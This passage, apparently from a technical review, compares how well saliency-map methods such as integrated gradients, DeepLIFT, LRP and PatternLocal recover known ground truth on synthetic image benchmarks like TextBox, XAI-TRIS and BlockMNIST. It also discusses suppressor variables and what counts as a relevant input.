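| CR4 | larger box | 1 for B, 0 for A | 1 with the smaller box, 0 without it |

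Each switch rule leaves two combinations unlabelled, because the label would depend on a letter and the image has none. Kim and colleagues exclude unlabelled combinations from the training data.

The ground truth for an image is the set of objects that decide its label under the rule. Under CR2, these are both boxes if both are present, the larger box if it appears without the smaller one, and the letter if there is no larger box. Some images contain no such object. Under the larger-box rule, for example, an image without that box has label 0 because the box is absent. No object decides the label in 21 of the 72 labelled combinations across the seven rules, so a map can correctly highlight a relevant object only in the other 51.

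### Checking that the networks learned the rules

Kim and colleagues compared the labels each network gives to images that differ in a single object, using 400 or 500 new images of every combination of objects. Under the both-boxes rule, for instance, the network gives label 1 to 96.8 per cent of the images with both boxes and an A, and label 0 to every image with only the larger box and an A. The smaller box must therefore cause the change in label.

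| Rule | Combinations with an accuracy below 99 per cent |
|---|---|
| Larger box | none |
| Letter | none |
| Both boxes | both boxes and A: 96.8; both boxes and B: 97.6 |
| CR1 | smaller box and A: 95; larger box and B: 95.75; both boxes and B: 97.5 |
| CR2 | both boxes and A: 97.5; both boxes and B: 91.25 |
| CR3 | smaller box and A: 98.75; both boxes and B: 90 |
| CR4 | smaller box and A: 95; smaller box and B: 92.25 |

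All other accuracies are at least 99.5 per cent, and under the two one-object rules they are all 100 per cent. At the lowest accuracy, 90 per cent, the network broke the rule on 40 of 400 images, and the ground truth for those images may be wrong. But wrong ground truth can't explain the worst maps in the study, because they come from a combination with 100 per cent accuracy.

### Two shares of a map's score

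Kim and colleagues measure mass accuracy, which they call by another name, and the share of a map's total score that falls on irrelevant objects. The rest of the score falls on the background. They count a map as a success if its mass accuracy is above 0.5, and as a failure if the share on irrelevant objects is larger than the mass accuracy.

They illustrate the measures with an invented map of two objects. The relevant object has 247 pixels, each scoring 1. Each pixel of the irrelevant object scores 0.8, and each background pixel scores 0.001. If the irrelevant object has about 100 pixels, the scores total 247 for the relevant object, 80 for the irrelevant one and just under 4 for the background. Mass accuracy is then 247/331 = 0.75, and the irrelevant object's share is 80/331 = 0.24.

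The same map gets a perfect intersection-over-union score. The evaluator keeps only the 247 highest-scoring pixels, because the relevant object contains 247 pixels. These all lie in the relevant object, so its overlap is 1 and the irrelevant object's is 0, even though every pixel of the irrelevant object scores 80 per cent as high as a relevant one. Kim and colleagues show that the score for a real integrated gradients map also changes considerably with the number of pixels kept.

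As the hitter and glove example showed, both measures can fail to detect that a map leaves out one of two relevant objects. SMERF can therefore show when a map assigns score to irrelevant objects, but a map that omits the smaller box entirely may still pass.

### Results when one object matters

The study covers 15 method variants: the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvnet, guided backpropagation, gradient×input, integrated gradients, four versions of LRP, two of DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network.

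| Methods | Mean mass accuracy, one-object rules | Mean mass accuracy, combined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvnet, guided backpropagation | below 0.5 | still low |
| Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | clearly above 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | above 0.5 | a larger drop |

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule did best under the one-object rules. It was the only variant to succeed on every combination with both a relevant and an irrelevant object. LRP with the ε rule also did well under the larger-box rule, where its mass accuracy stayed above 0.5 even on its worst combination.

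The black background probably explains much of the gap between the first two groups in the table. Black pixels always get a score of 0 under gradient×input and LRP's ε rule, and also under integrated gradients and DeepLIFT if the reference is black. If the image contains only the larger box, their entire score falls on that box, whatever the network has learned. The gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvnet and guided backpropagation can also spread their score over the roughly 4,000 black pixels.

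Because the shapes are white on black, a map can also score well without using any information about the network. In an image with both boxes under the larger-box rule, a map that colours every white pixel equally puts 100/116 = 0.86 of its score on the relevant box. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that methods may look better than they are on any benchmark whose ground-truth objects stand out visually. Kim and colleagues included two controls that don't use the network, an edge detector and a random map. A score above 0.5 is weak evidence for a method unless it is also higher than the controls' scores.

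### Irrelevant objects take score away

When Kim and colleagues sorted the images by number of objects, the methods that did well under the one-object rules did worse on images with more objects. With each additional object, mass accuracy fell and the irrelevant share rose, although the rule and the network stayed the same. Under the larger-box rule, almost all methods had their lowest mass accuracy on images with all three objects. Intersection-over-union hardly changed, because it ignores the weaker score on the added objects.

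Part of this effect follows from the black background, because an added letter brings new white pixels that can receive a score.

The signs of the scores may matter too. Kim and colleagues' two shares can never add up to more than 1. This is guaranteed only if all scores are non-negative, so the measures do not distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Suppose the larger box has 100 pixels that each score +0.02, for a total of 2, and an irrelevant letter has 100 pixels, half at +0.02 and half at −0.02. The letter's total is correctly 0. If the evaluator drops the minus signs, the letter's total also becomes 2, and mass accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5. Small positive and negative scores like these are likely because a network's early layers respond to the edges of every shape, including shapes that later layers filter out.

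To someone using the maps, a coloured letter looks relevant whether the colour comes from the network or from the way the software displays negative numbers.

### Results when several objects matter

Under the combined rules, all methods had a lower mean mass accuracy, and none reached an intersection-over-union of 0.5. A larger share of the score went to irrelevant objects, and for some methods that share was about as large as the mass accuracy.

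Results differed widely between combinations, which the means do not show. In images with both relevant and irrelevant objects, no method succeeded on every combination under any of the four switch rules. Even DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, which had divided the score correctly in the minimum network, failed on some combinations under each rule. LRP with the ε rule succeeded on every combination under the both-boxes rule, but only two combinations count there: both boxes with an A and both boxes with a B. Kim and colleagues' poster reports that, under the combined rules, almost all methods gave irrelevant objects more of the score than relevant ones in more than half of the images.

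A letter or box with more pixels can collect more score, so the shares may favour large objects. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the average score per pixel. Under the larger-box rule, relevant pixels always scored higher on average than irrelevant ones. Under the letter rule there were a few small reversals, and under the combined rules some combinations had much larger ones. The number of pixels is therefore not the whole explanation.

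The comparison between one-object and combined rules is flawed because the networks for the combined rules were also larger, and a larger network might produce worse maps even for a simple rule. Kim and colleagues used three convolutional and two fully connected layers for the one-object rules. That network couldn't learn the combined rules with high accuracy, so for those they used four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and made the layers larger. The training sets also differed, with 150,000 images for the switch rules and 16,000 or 24,000 for the one-object rules.

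A check with two architectures, AlexNet and VGG16, makes this explanation less likely. Each architecture learned both types of rule, and the maps still got worse under the combined rules, both on average and on the worst combination. The check doesn't cover DeepLIFT, because its software couldn't handle the max-pooling layers that both architectures use.

### The letter B instead of the larger box

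The lowest scores come from CR2, on images that contain the larger box and the letter B. The network gives these images label 0. The rule shows which changes would alter the label:

| Change to the image | Label |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| remove the B | 0 |
| replace the B with an A | 0 |
| remove the larger box | 1 |
| add the smaller box | 1 |

The letter has no influence on the label when the larger box is present, so a map should mark the box, not the letter. Most methods gave the letter more of the score than the box. This combination had the lowest mass accuracy under CR2 for 13 of the 15 variants, and all the values were below 0.5.

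Someone who saw such a map would conclude that the network had used the letter, and might then expect a B to produce label 0. But a B produces label 1 whenever the letter affects the label.

Results for other combinations under CR2 also fit a tendency to highlight the letter regardless of its role. Most of the methods succeeded on images with the smaller box and a letter, where the letter decides the label. They failed when the larger box was present, with or without the smaller one, and the letter was irrelevant. A method that always marked the letter would produce the same pattern. A high score on one combination may therefore be a coincidence, and an average over combinations can make such a method look partly right.

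### Maps that look the same under different rules

Kim and colleagues also showed the same four images to networks trained on different rules and drew a map for each network with integrated gradients, one of the better methods in the study. Nearly every map coloured every object. In one image, the larger box looked most important even for the networks trained on the letter rule and on CR1, although neither rule depended on that box in that image. DeepLIFT, the gradient and a version of LRP gave similarly uninformative maps.

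In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues show the audience four networks' maps of one image and ask whether any of the networks relies only on the letter. For this image, the maps should have marked, in order, the larger box, the letter, both boxes, and the letter. The maps are hard to tell apart without knowing the answer.

The similarity probably has several causes. Integrated gradients with a black reference can give nonzero scores only to the white pixels, and the images contain few of these, so every map is limited to the same shapes. All the networks also have to detect edges and corners before they can distinguish a letter from a box, and the early layers that do this respond to irrelevant shapes too. Finally, integrated gradients adds up the gradients over all stages of the fade from black. A network may respond to a letter while the larger box is still too dim to override it,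 and the letter's score includes those stages even though the letter has no influence in the finished image.

The all-black reference image causes a further problem. It contains no objects, and under the letter rule, CR1 and CR2 it has no label. The networks for these rules were not trained on such an image, so their output for it is arbitrary, but completeness still requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output for the explained image and this arbitrary output. Under CR3 and CR4, the black image has label 0. If the explained image also has label 0, the two outputs may differ little, in which case positive and negative scores must largely cancel, as they did for exclusive-or.

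Kim and colleagues did not search for the best settings of any method. Other reference images, or a different noise level for SmoothGrad, might have improved the results. The study is therefore better evidence of what a typical user would get than of the best a method can do, because a user who doesn't know the labelling rule has no ground truth for tuning the settings.

### Adversarial training and stadium backgrounds

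Adversarial training teaches a network to answer correctly even when an image contains tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead it. In 2021, Shah and colleagues reported that gradient maps of such networks are better at ignoring irrelevant parts of an image, based on experiments that included composite digit images. Kim and colleagues found some support for this under the one-object rules, where the gradient and SmoothGrad did better on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. All methods still did markedly worse under the combined rules than under the one-object rules.

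They also replaced the black background, first with random coloured noise and then with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still learned the rules, with accuracies between 93 and 99 per cent on the stadium images, but the maps got worse. The lowest mass accuracies fell on noise, even under the one-object rules, and fell further on stadiums. On the stadium images, every method scored far below 0.5 on its worst combination under the one-object rules. The worst scores were lower still under the combined rules, though the difference between the two sets of rules was smaller than on black. Kim and colleagues infer that results on a black background are an optimistic upper limit for realistic images.

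A later benchmark suggests that a detailed background is not always so harmful. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) placed single shapes on photographs of textures and trained convolutional networks to recognise the shapes. When every shape was equally common on every background, gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT put about 95 per cent of their score on the shape or within a few pixels of its edge. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the share was about 70 per cent. The 95 per cent figures are averages for images with one object, whereas the stadium result describes the worst combination of several.

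### Is an overridden letter really irrelevant?

Under CR2, the B next to the larger box has no influence on the label. However, a map explains a class score, which can change without changing the label. Suppose the network computes its score for label 1 as t − b, where t is the evidence from the letter and b the evidence from the larger box. With both at 1, the score is 0. Because this network only adds and subtracts, gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero reference all give the letter +1 and the box −1. Removing the letter lowers the score from 0 to −1, so the letter does affect the score. But when the evaluator takes absolute values, half of the total attribution falls on the letter, which counts as irrelevant.

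Kim and colleagues checked which labels the networks gave, and that check can't rule out such a case. *FunnyBirds* (2023) uses a later set of synthetic bird images. It removes individual parts of a bird and measures how the network's output changes, so the ground truth comes from the network's behaviour and not from a labelling rule.

Lee and colleagues would count a score of zero on a cancelled input as an error, whereas Kim and colleagues would count any nonzero score on an overridden letter as one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the risk, but it means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In their test networks, one input cancels the effect of another. If the cancelled input would have added 2 to the output, its correct score is +2 and the cancelling input's is −2.

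Gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did poorly by this standard on hand-built networks, for a different reason than in TextBox. The cancelling input switches off a ReLU, so the gradient becomes zero and both inputs score 0. Shapley values had about a third of the error, though they aren't exact. In the example they would be +1 and −1, because the first input adds 2 if it comes before the cancelling input and nothing if it comes after. On trained networks, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had about the same error as Shapley values. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so some remain switched on.

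Which definition is appropriate depends on what a developer wants to know. The B is irrelevant if she wants to know what she could remove without changing the answer, but it belongs on the map if she wants to see all the evidence the network detected, including evidence that was outweighed. In that case, the map should preferably use a sign to show that the B counted towards label 1. A heat map without signs can't show which label the B supported, so colouring the B is misleading under either definition.

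Conversely, the ground truth sometimes marks an object as relevant even though removing it doesn't change the label. Under CR2, an image with the larger box and an A has label 0. Without the box, the label depends on the A and is still 0. The ground truth marks the box because it is the switch, but removing any single object leaves the label unchanged. Each of the four switch rules has two such combinations. Low mass accuracy on these eight combinations is weaker evidence against a method than low mass accuracy on the larger box with a B, where removing the box reverses the label.

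### Labels that depend on a missing object

The image with the larger box and the B has label 0 partly because the smaller box is absent. Adding the smaller box would change the label to 1, but a saliency map can't highlight a box that isn't in the image. Kim and colleagues leave out combinations with no relevant object when they compute mass accuracy, so this limitation doesn't lower the methods' scores.

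In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) used a small network to examine the problem. The network detects whether an image contains a green pixel. Images of both classes have between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours, which carry no information about the class. The output for "no green pixel" receives a positive signal from the other colours and a negative one from green. For an image without green, integrated gradients therefore marks the other pixels. These pixels do supply the positive signal, but the map does not show that the absence of green matters.

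Their remedy is to compute the map for the same output on images of the other class. A green pixel in such an image gets a negative score for "no green pixel", which shows that its presence counts against this answer. In TextBox, one could map the score for label 0 under CR2 on an image with both boxes. A negative score on the smaller box would suggest that label 0 depends on that box being absent. This requires additional maps, and Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative score may also be noise.

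The problem also occurs outside toy networks. Hesse and colleagues studied units in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by pasting small patches into the images that activated each unit most strongly. In the network VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen because they suppressed the unit lowered it to 0.94. In several of the units they examined, the suppressing patches came from closely related classes, such as another breed of dog.

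### Later tests with known logical rules

These later studies use their own data and don't rerun TextBox, so they don't show how its figures would change with tuned settings. The closest follow-up, *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025), tested 14 methods on 21 datasets built from the logical operations AND, OR and exclusive-or. The inputs are short rows of numbers, not images, and in most datasets some of those numbers never affect the label. An earlier paper on the same framework, *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024), found that information about the class can be hidden in the order of the scores.

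Schwenke and Atzmueller derived the ground truth from the logical formula. For example, if an AND is true, all its inputs are needed, but if it is false, a single false input is enough to explain the result. They used only networks with 100 per cent test accuracy and counted how often at least one needed input scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. They also chose the treatment of negative scores that worked best for each method, so one of the doubts about TextBox does not apply here.

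Averaged over the classes, integrated gradients made this error in 26 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any method, compared with 32 per cent for DeepLIFT and 46 per cent for the basic version of LRP. No method was reliable throughout, and exclusive-or was difficult for all of them. These results, from networks that made no test errors, confirm Kim and colleagues' main finding, although the inputs were short rows of numbers, which are even less like photographs than letters and boxes are.

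Deconvnet and DeepLIFT both had an error rate of 32 per cent here, although deconvnet was among the weakest methods in TextBox. The comparison isn't exact, because deconvnet ran only on convolutional networks and DeepLIFT also ran on transformers. But most inputs in these datasets are −1 or 1, so the images have no large area of zeros where DeepLIFT automatically gives no score. The similar error rates therefore fit the suspicion that some of DeepLIFT's advantage in TextBox came from the black background.

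## Two shapes whose signs must be compared

Most TextBox images have a plain black background, which is of no use to a network. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses noisy backgrounds instead. A noisy background can help a network even if it carries no information about the label, and researchers disagree about whether a saliency map should mark it in that case.

### Four tasks with a T and an L

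The 64×64-pixel greyscale images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In the exclusive-or task, every image has a T near the top left corner and an L near the bottom right. Each shape is either brighter or darker than the background. The label is 0 if both are brighter or both are darker, and 1 if they differ. All four combinations are equally common, so knowing whether one shape is brighter or darker doesn't help predict the label.

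| Task | What decides the label | Test accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right | 86–100 |
| Multiplicative | the same, but the shape scales the background's brightness instead of adding to it | 86–100 |
| Moving shapes | a T or an L at a random position and rotation | 89–100 |
| Exclusive-or | whether the T and the L have the same sign | 99.9–100 |

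Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel is independent of its neighbours; smooth noise, which is heavily blurred white noise; and photographs from ImageNet. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each of the twelve combinations of task and background. They trained a network with four fully connected layers and a convolutional network with four convolutional layers, plus a linear classifier for the linear task.

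The ground truth is the pixels that the shapes cover. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it also includes the place where the other shape would have been, since an empty top left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right. For exclusive-or, the accuracies support the ground truth well, because a network that ignored one of the shapes would be right only half the time, so a network with 99.9 per cent accuracy must use both.

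### What the measures reward

Clark and colleagues use mass accuracy and a measure based on the earth mover's distance. The second measure treats the map as a heap of sand and computes the least total distance the sand must be moved to spread it evenly over the relevant pixels. They divide this distance by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect map gets 1. Both measures use absolute values, so the signs of the pixel scores don't matter.

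They chose lenient measures because a network may need only some of a shape's pixels. But a map that highlights only the T still has a mass accuracy of 1, as in the example of the hitter and the glove. The earth mover's score does fall when the L is missing. If the shapes were half the image's diagonal apart, half of the map's mass would have to move that far, and the score would be 0.75.

A map can also score well without depending on the image. The two shapes occupy the same places in every exclusive-or image, so a fixed map that highlights a T and an L in those places would score perfectly on both measures.

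### An edge filter beats most of the methods

The study covers sixteen methods, including the gradient, guided backpropagation, deconvnet, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME and four approximations of Shapley values, among them DeepSHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. Clark and colleagues compare the methods with four controls that ignore the network: two edge filters, a random map and the image itself.

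No method was best in every setting, and in most settings the scores were close. DeepSHAP and two of the other Shapley approximations were nearly indistinguishable, while LIME did badly on all tasks. In the linear task, the choice of network made little difference. Maps of the convolutional network were much better than maps of the fully connected one with moving shapes, but worse in the exclusive-or and multiplicative tasks.

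On smooth backgrounds, a Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the methods in the exclusive-or and moving-shapes tasks. The filter computes how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. On a smooth background, this difference is close to zero except at the edges of the shapes, and every shape in these images is relevant. White noise varies sharply from pixel to pixel, so the filter responds everywhere and loses its advantage.

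The result for exclusive-or is less secure than the one for moving shapes. On precision, a third measure based only on the highest-scoring pixels, most methods beat the controls in most settings. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) reran the benchmark with tuned settings and found edge filters competitive only for moving shapes on smooth backgrounds. The moving shapes are also unusually conspicuous. Clark and colleagues raised the contrast in each task until the networks reached 80 per cent accuracy, which on white noise gave moving shapes a weight of 0.575 in the image, compared with 0.1 for exclusive-or.

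The errors that XAI-TRIS detects are mostly importance assigned to the background, so the low scores have a different cause from the blank map that integrated gradients produced for exclusive-or in the hand calculation. That calculation represented a dark patch as 0 and used a black reference. In XAI-TRIS, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the reference of 0 is a mid-grey image without shapes. If the network multiplies the two signs, integrated gradients gives each shape half of the output.

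### Why PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best

PatternNet and PatternAttribution had the best results on exclusive-or. Both methods use training data as well as the network. For each neuron, they estimate which part of its input rises and falls with its output. In the backward pass, PatternNet replaces the neuron's weights with this pattern, and PatternAttribution replaces them with the pattern multiplied by the weights.

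This works for exclusive-or because the methods analyze neurons rather than the label directly. The T's brightness has no correlation with the label, but a network that compares signs needs units that respond, for example, when both shapes are bright, and the output of such a unit rises with the brightness of each shape. Clark and colleagues add that the methods tend to learn the complete pattern of both shapes. In the exclusive-or task this pattern is the ground truth for every image, so the success may depend heavily on the fixed positions. Both methods did worse with moving shapes. The exclusive-or results also cover only the fully connected network, because the convolutional version needed for their software often failed to train.

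### An input that only cancels noise

Most methods produced worse maps with smooth backgrounds than with white noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, inputs that have no statistical link to the label but help a model cancel noise in another input.

Suppose the label is a signal of +1 or −1. One input records the signal plus noise, and the other records only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

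If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are (4, 3). The model f = x₁ − x₂ returns 4 − 3 = 1 and always recovers the signal exactly. Gradient×input returns (4, −3). Because the model is linear, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP's ε rule give the same scores with a zero reference.

Yet x₂ alone is useless for predicting the label. If the signal is −1 and the noise is still 3, the inputs are (2, 3) and the scores are (2, −3), so the score of x₂ is −3 for either label. The magnitude of this score also grows with the noise. With a signal of 1 and noise of 30, the scores are (31, −30), although the output is still 1.

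This can happen even when the cancellation is not exact. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive the best possible classifier for the case where x₂ is only correlated with the noise in x₁, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the correlation is 0.8 and both noises have the same spread, the weight on x₂ is −0.8 times the weight on x₁. The linear pattern method, which PatternNet builds on, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. Since the noise doesn't vary with the signal, x₂ scores exactly 0.

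In an image with smooth noise, a background pixel beside the T has nearly the same noise as a pixel inside the T, so a network can subtract one from the other. The accuracies suggest that the networks did this. In the linear task, they reached 99.9 to 100 per cent on smooth backgrounds but only 88 to 90 per cent on white noise, even though the shapes had a higher weight there (0.03 instead of 0.02).

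### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Clark and colleagues count any score on such a background pixel as an error, because they think a region should count as important only if it is statistically linked to the label or the designer built the link in. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) defend this position in *Explainable AI needs formalization* by looking at how people use maps. A radiologist who sees colour on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a good model. A researcher may take a highlighted gene for a cause of disease. An auditor may see a high score on a person's sex and conclude that a hiring model discriminates, when the model may be removing the influence of sex from another input. In their medical example, blood pressure may predict a disease that age doesn't predict, but a good model also needs the patient's age because normal blood pressure depends on it.

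The opposing view is that a saliency map describes the model, and the model uses x₂. Replacing the 3 with 0 changes the output from 1 to 4. If x₂ is the only input that differs from the reference, Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity requirement means that integrated gradients must give it a nonzero score. A developer also has a practical reason to want x₂ marked, since the predictions will fail if its sensor breaks, and she would get no warning of this from a map that omits x₂.

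The two sides are considering different changes to the input. Editing x₂ alone changes the output. But if the noise changes, for instance because the light in a room gets brighter, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" an input, since the output there is statistically independent of x₂. Removal tests can't settle the disagreement, because they edit inputs in isolation. Wilming and colleagues show that the common test of deleting an input and measuring the loss of accuracy also makes suppressors look important.

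Exclusive-or images are a problem for definitions of relevance that consider each input alone. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give an input a non-zero score only if that input by itself has a statistical link to the label. Neither the T nor the L has such a link, so under this rule a correct map of an exclusive-or image would be blank. Clark and colleagues describe their exclusive-or ground truth as equivalent to a definition by statistical dependence, but this isn't true for individual pixels. The shapes are relevant only because of the link that the designer built in.

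Looking at inputs jointly doesn't separate the cases either. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that x₂ depends on the label once x₁ is known. An x₁ of 4 could come from either signal, and x₂ is then needed to tell which. The L has the same role once the T is known. The cases differ in how the data arise. The label determines how the signs of the T and the L go together, but it has no effect on the noise. A user with ordinary photographs rarely knows how the data arose.

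The other side questions the benchmark's ground truth. *AttributionLab* (2023) argues that even perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a network follows the labelling rule, and concludes that a fair test needs a designed network as well as designed data. Even *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a platform for running such benchmarks from the group that developed XAI-TRIS, acknowledges that trained models use suppressors in practice. A map that colours the smooth background may therefore describe the network accurately.

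Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. Their examples are credit scoring, where an applicant wants to know what would change the model's decision, and biology, where a researcher wants to learn about the genes. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the tension as a basic one for Shapley-based methods. Haufe and colleagues, in the April 2026 version of their paper, accept that several notions of a correct explanation can coexist, and that a developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs to know everything the model uses. But they complain that the inventors of saliency methods seldom specify which question a map answers.

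### Errors under either view

The Laplace filter's better score on smooth backgrounds counts against the saliency methods only if they are meant to explain the data. A map that explains the model can score worse because the ground truth leaves out part of what the network uses. Differences between networks are likewise a failure only if the aim is to explain the data, since two networks with equal accuracy can rely on different pixels, and faithful maps of them would then differ.

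High scores on the background are harder to justify when the noise is white. The noise in each pixel is then independent, so a background pixel can neither predict the label nor help cancel noise in other pixels. Scoring such a pixel as important is wrong under the data view. It is also wrong under the model view, unless the network has learned useless weights for the background, which can happen in a network with thousands of inputs. XAI-TRIS can't rule this out because nobody set the networks' weights by hand.

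The label depends on both shapes and the networks must use both, so a map that omits the T or the L is wrong under both views, provided that the data view accepts links built in by the designer. Integrated gradients made the same error on the minimum network, where it gave one of two necessary patches a score of 0, and that example contains no noise to cancel. XAI-TRIS provides little evidence about such omissions because its measures penalize them only lightly.

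Suppressors also can't explain every failure of the model-based methods. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) find that neither LIME nor Shapley values, when computed for a single prediction, reliably identify the inputs that matter for it, even when the computation is exact and the inputs are independent.

### Removing the correlations before training

If correlated noise causes the problem, one remedy is to remove the correlations by whitening the data. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tested five whitening transformations in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), applying them to an 8×8 version of XAI-TRIS and training new networks on the results. Three of the transformations raised the scores on smooth backgrounds, averaged over tasks and methods, almost to the level for white noise. The gain varied considerably between saliency methods and networks.

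The theoretical results are less encouraging. In the example with two inputs, only one of the five transformations, partial regression, removes the weight on the suppressor, and it was among the least effective on images. The study concludes that whitening offers no fundamental protection. Whitening also does not help a developer who has to check an existing model, because training on transformed images produces a different network for the map to explain.

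### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, corrects the map without changing the network, by applying the pattern method near one image at a time. It starts with a linear approximation of the network around the image being explained, which can come from the gradient or from LIME. It then computes the approximation's output for each training image, giving more weight to images that resemble the one being explained. A pixel's score is its covariance with these outputs, divided by their variance plus a small constant for stability.

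They demonstrate it on an exclusive-or problem with a suppressor. Two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, determine the label by whether their signs match, and noise d contaminates both:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The best classifier uses the sign of f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. If s₁ = −1, s₂ = 1 and d = 2, the inputs are (1, −1, 2) and f is −1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (suppressor) |
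|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| PatternLocal, all data weighted equally (constant near 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but assigns two thirds of its absolute score to the suppressor. In PatternLocal, the contributions to the suppressor's covariance cancel. If the noise has a variance of 1, x₁ and x₂ each contribute 1 and x₃ contributes −2.

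Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any local weighting that treats all directions alike, but they assume in their proof that the weighting leaves the covariances unchanged. This is true only if the neighbourhood includes practically all the data. With signals and noise of standard deviation 1 and a bell-shaped weighting of the same width, PatternLocal's scores are in the ratio 1 : −1 : −1, so the suppressor's score is as large in magnitude as either signal input's. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the scores return to those of the gradient.

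On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods in the exclusive-or task. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white noise with smooth noise, every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed stable. PatternLocal also beat the other saliency methods with moving shapes on smooth backgrounds, but it was no better than the edge filters there, and sometimes worse.

The comparison favours PatternLocal in one respect. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its maps with the true shapes on separate validation images, which a user without ground truth can't do. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the gradient and DeepLIFT had none.

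The results were also mixed on a more realistic test, which used brain scans with three to five artificial lesions. The network had to classify the lesions as round or irregular. PatternLocal and LIME divided each scan into small regions and scored each region. The table shows the unsubtracted earth mover's distance, where lower is better, and mass accuracy, where higher is better.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Mass accuracy, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Mass accuracy, scores above 0.9 |
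|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.031 | 0.102 | 0.173 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.029 | 0.196 | 0.024 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.166 | 0.462 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.171 | 0.431 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.000 |

PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and even the Laplace filter when all scores were included. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to compare only scores above 0.9, since a reader looks mainly at the strongest colours. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients still had a much higher mass accuracy on average, with large variation between scans. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks doesn't fit these figures.

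In the NeurIPS version, Gjølbye and colleagues add a test on recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements. They judge the maps physiologically plausible, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with known regions. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to the image, and it relies on the same pixel showing roughly the same thing in every image. Standardised brain scans nearly meet this condition, but ordinary photographs usually don't.

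## Composite images with a block that carries no information

Low scores on XAI-TRIS are hard to interpret because the networks may use the noisy background. A region that looks the same in every image avoids this problem, since a network can't use it to cancel noise. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) builds a dataset around such a region.

### A digit and an empty pattern

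Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two 28×28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset, and this digit is the image's label. The other, the null block, always contains the same square with two diagonals. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

Shah and colleagues trained a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a small fully connected one, and both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. The ground truth is the digit block. To check that the networks relied on it, they set every pixel of the null block to zero, and the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. The check is useful because the null block's pattern shows which half doesn't contain the digit, and a network could have used that to decide where to look.

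| Training | Position of the digit | What the gradient marks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | random | digit and pattern |
| ordinary | always on top | digit |
| adversarial | random | digit |

For ordinarily trained networks with the null block in a random position, the gradient highlighted the block's pattern as well as the digit in all 40 example images. Over the whole test set, the null block contained a much larger share of the highest-scoring pixels for these networks than for adversarially trained ones. The results were similar for distinguishing 2 from 4, distinguishing 3 from 7, and classifying all ten digits.

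### Why the gradient marks the empty block

Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage. Because the digit can be in either half, the network has to be able to recognise a 0 or a 1 in both. When the digit is at the bottom, the top half contains only the pattern, which doesn't favour either label. But if someone brightened the top pixels where the stroke of a 0 would normally be, the score for 0 would still rise. The gradient measures this sensitivity, so it is non-zero in the top half.

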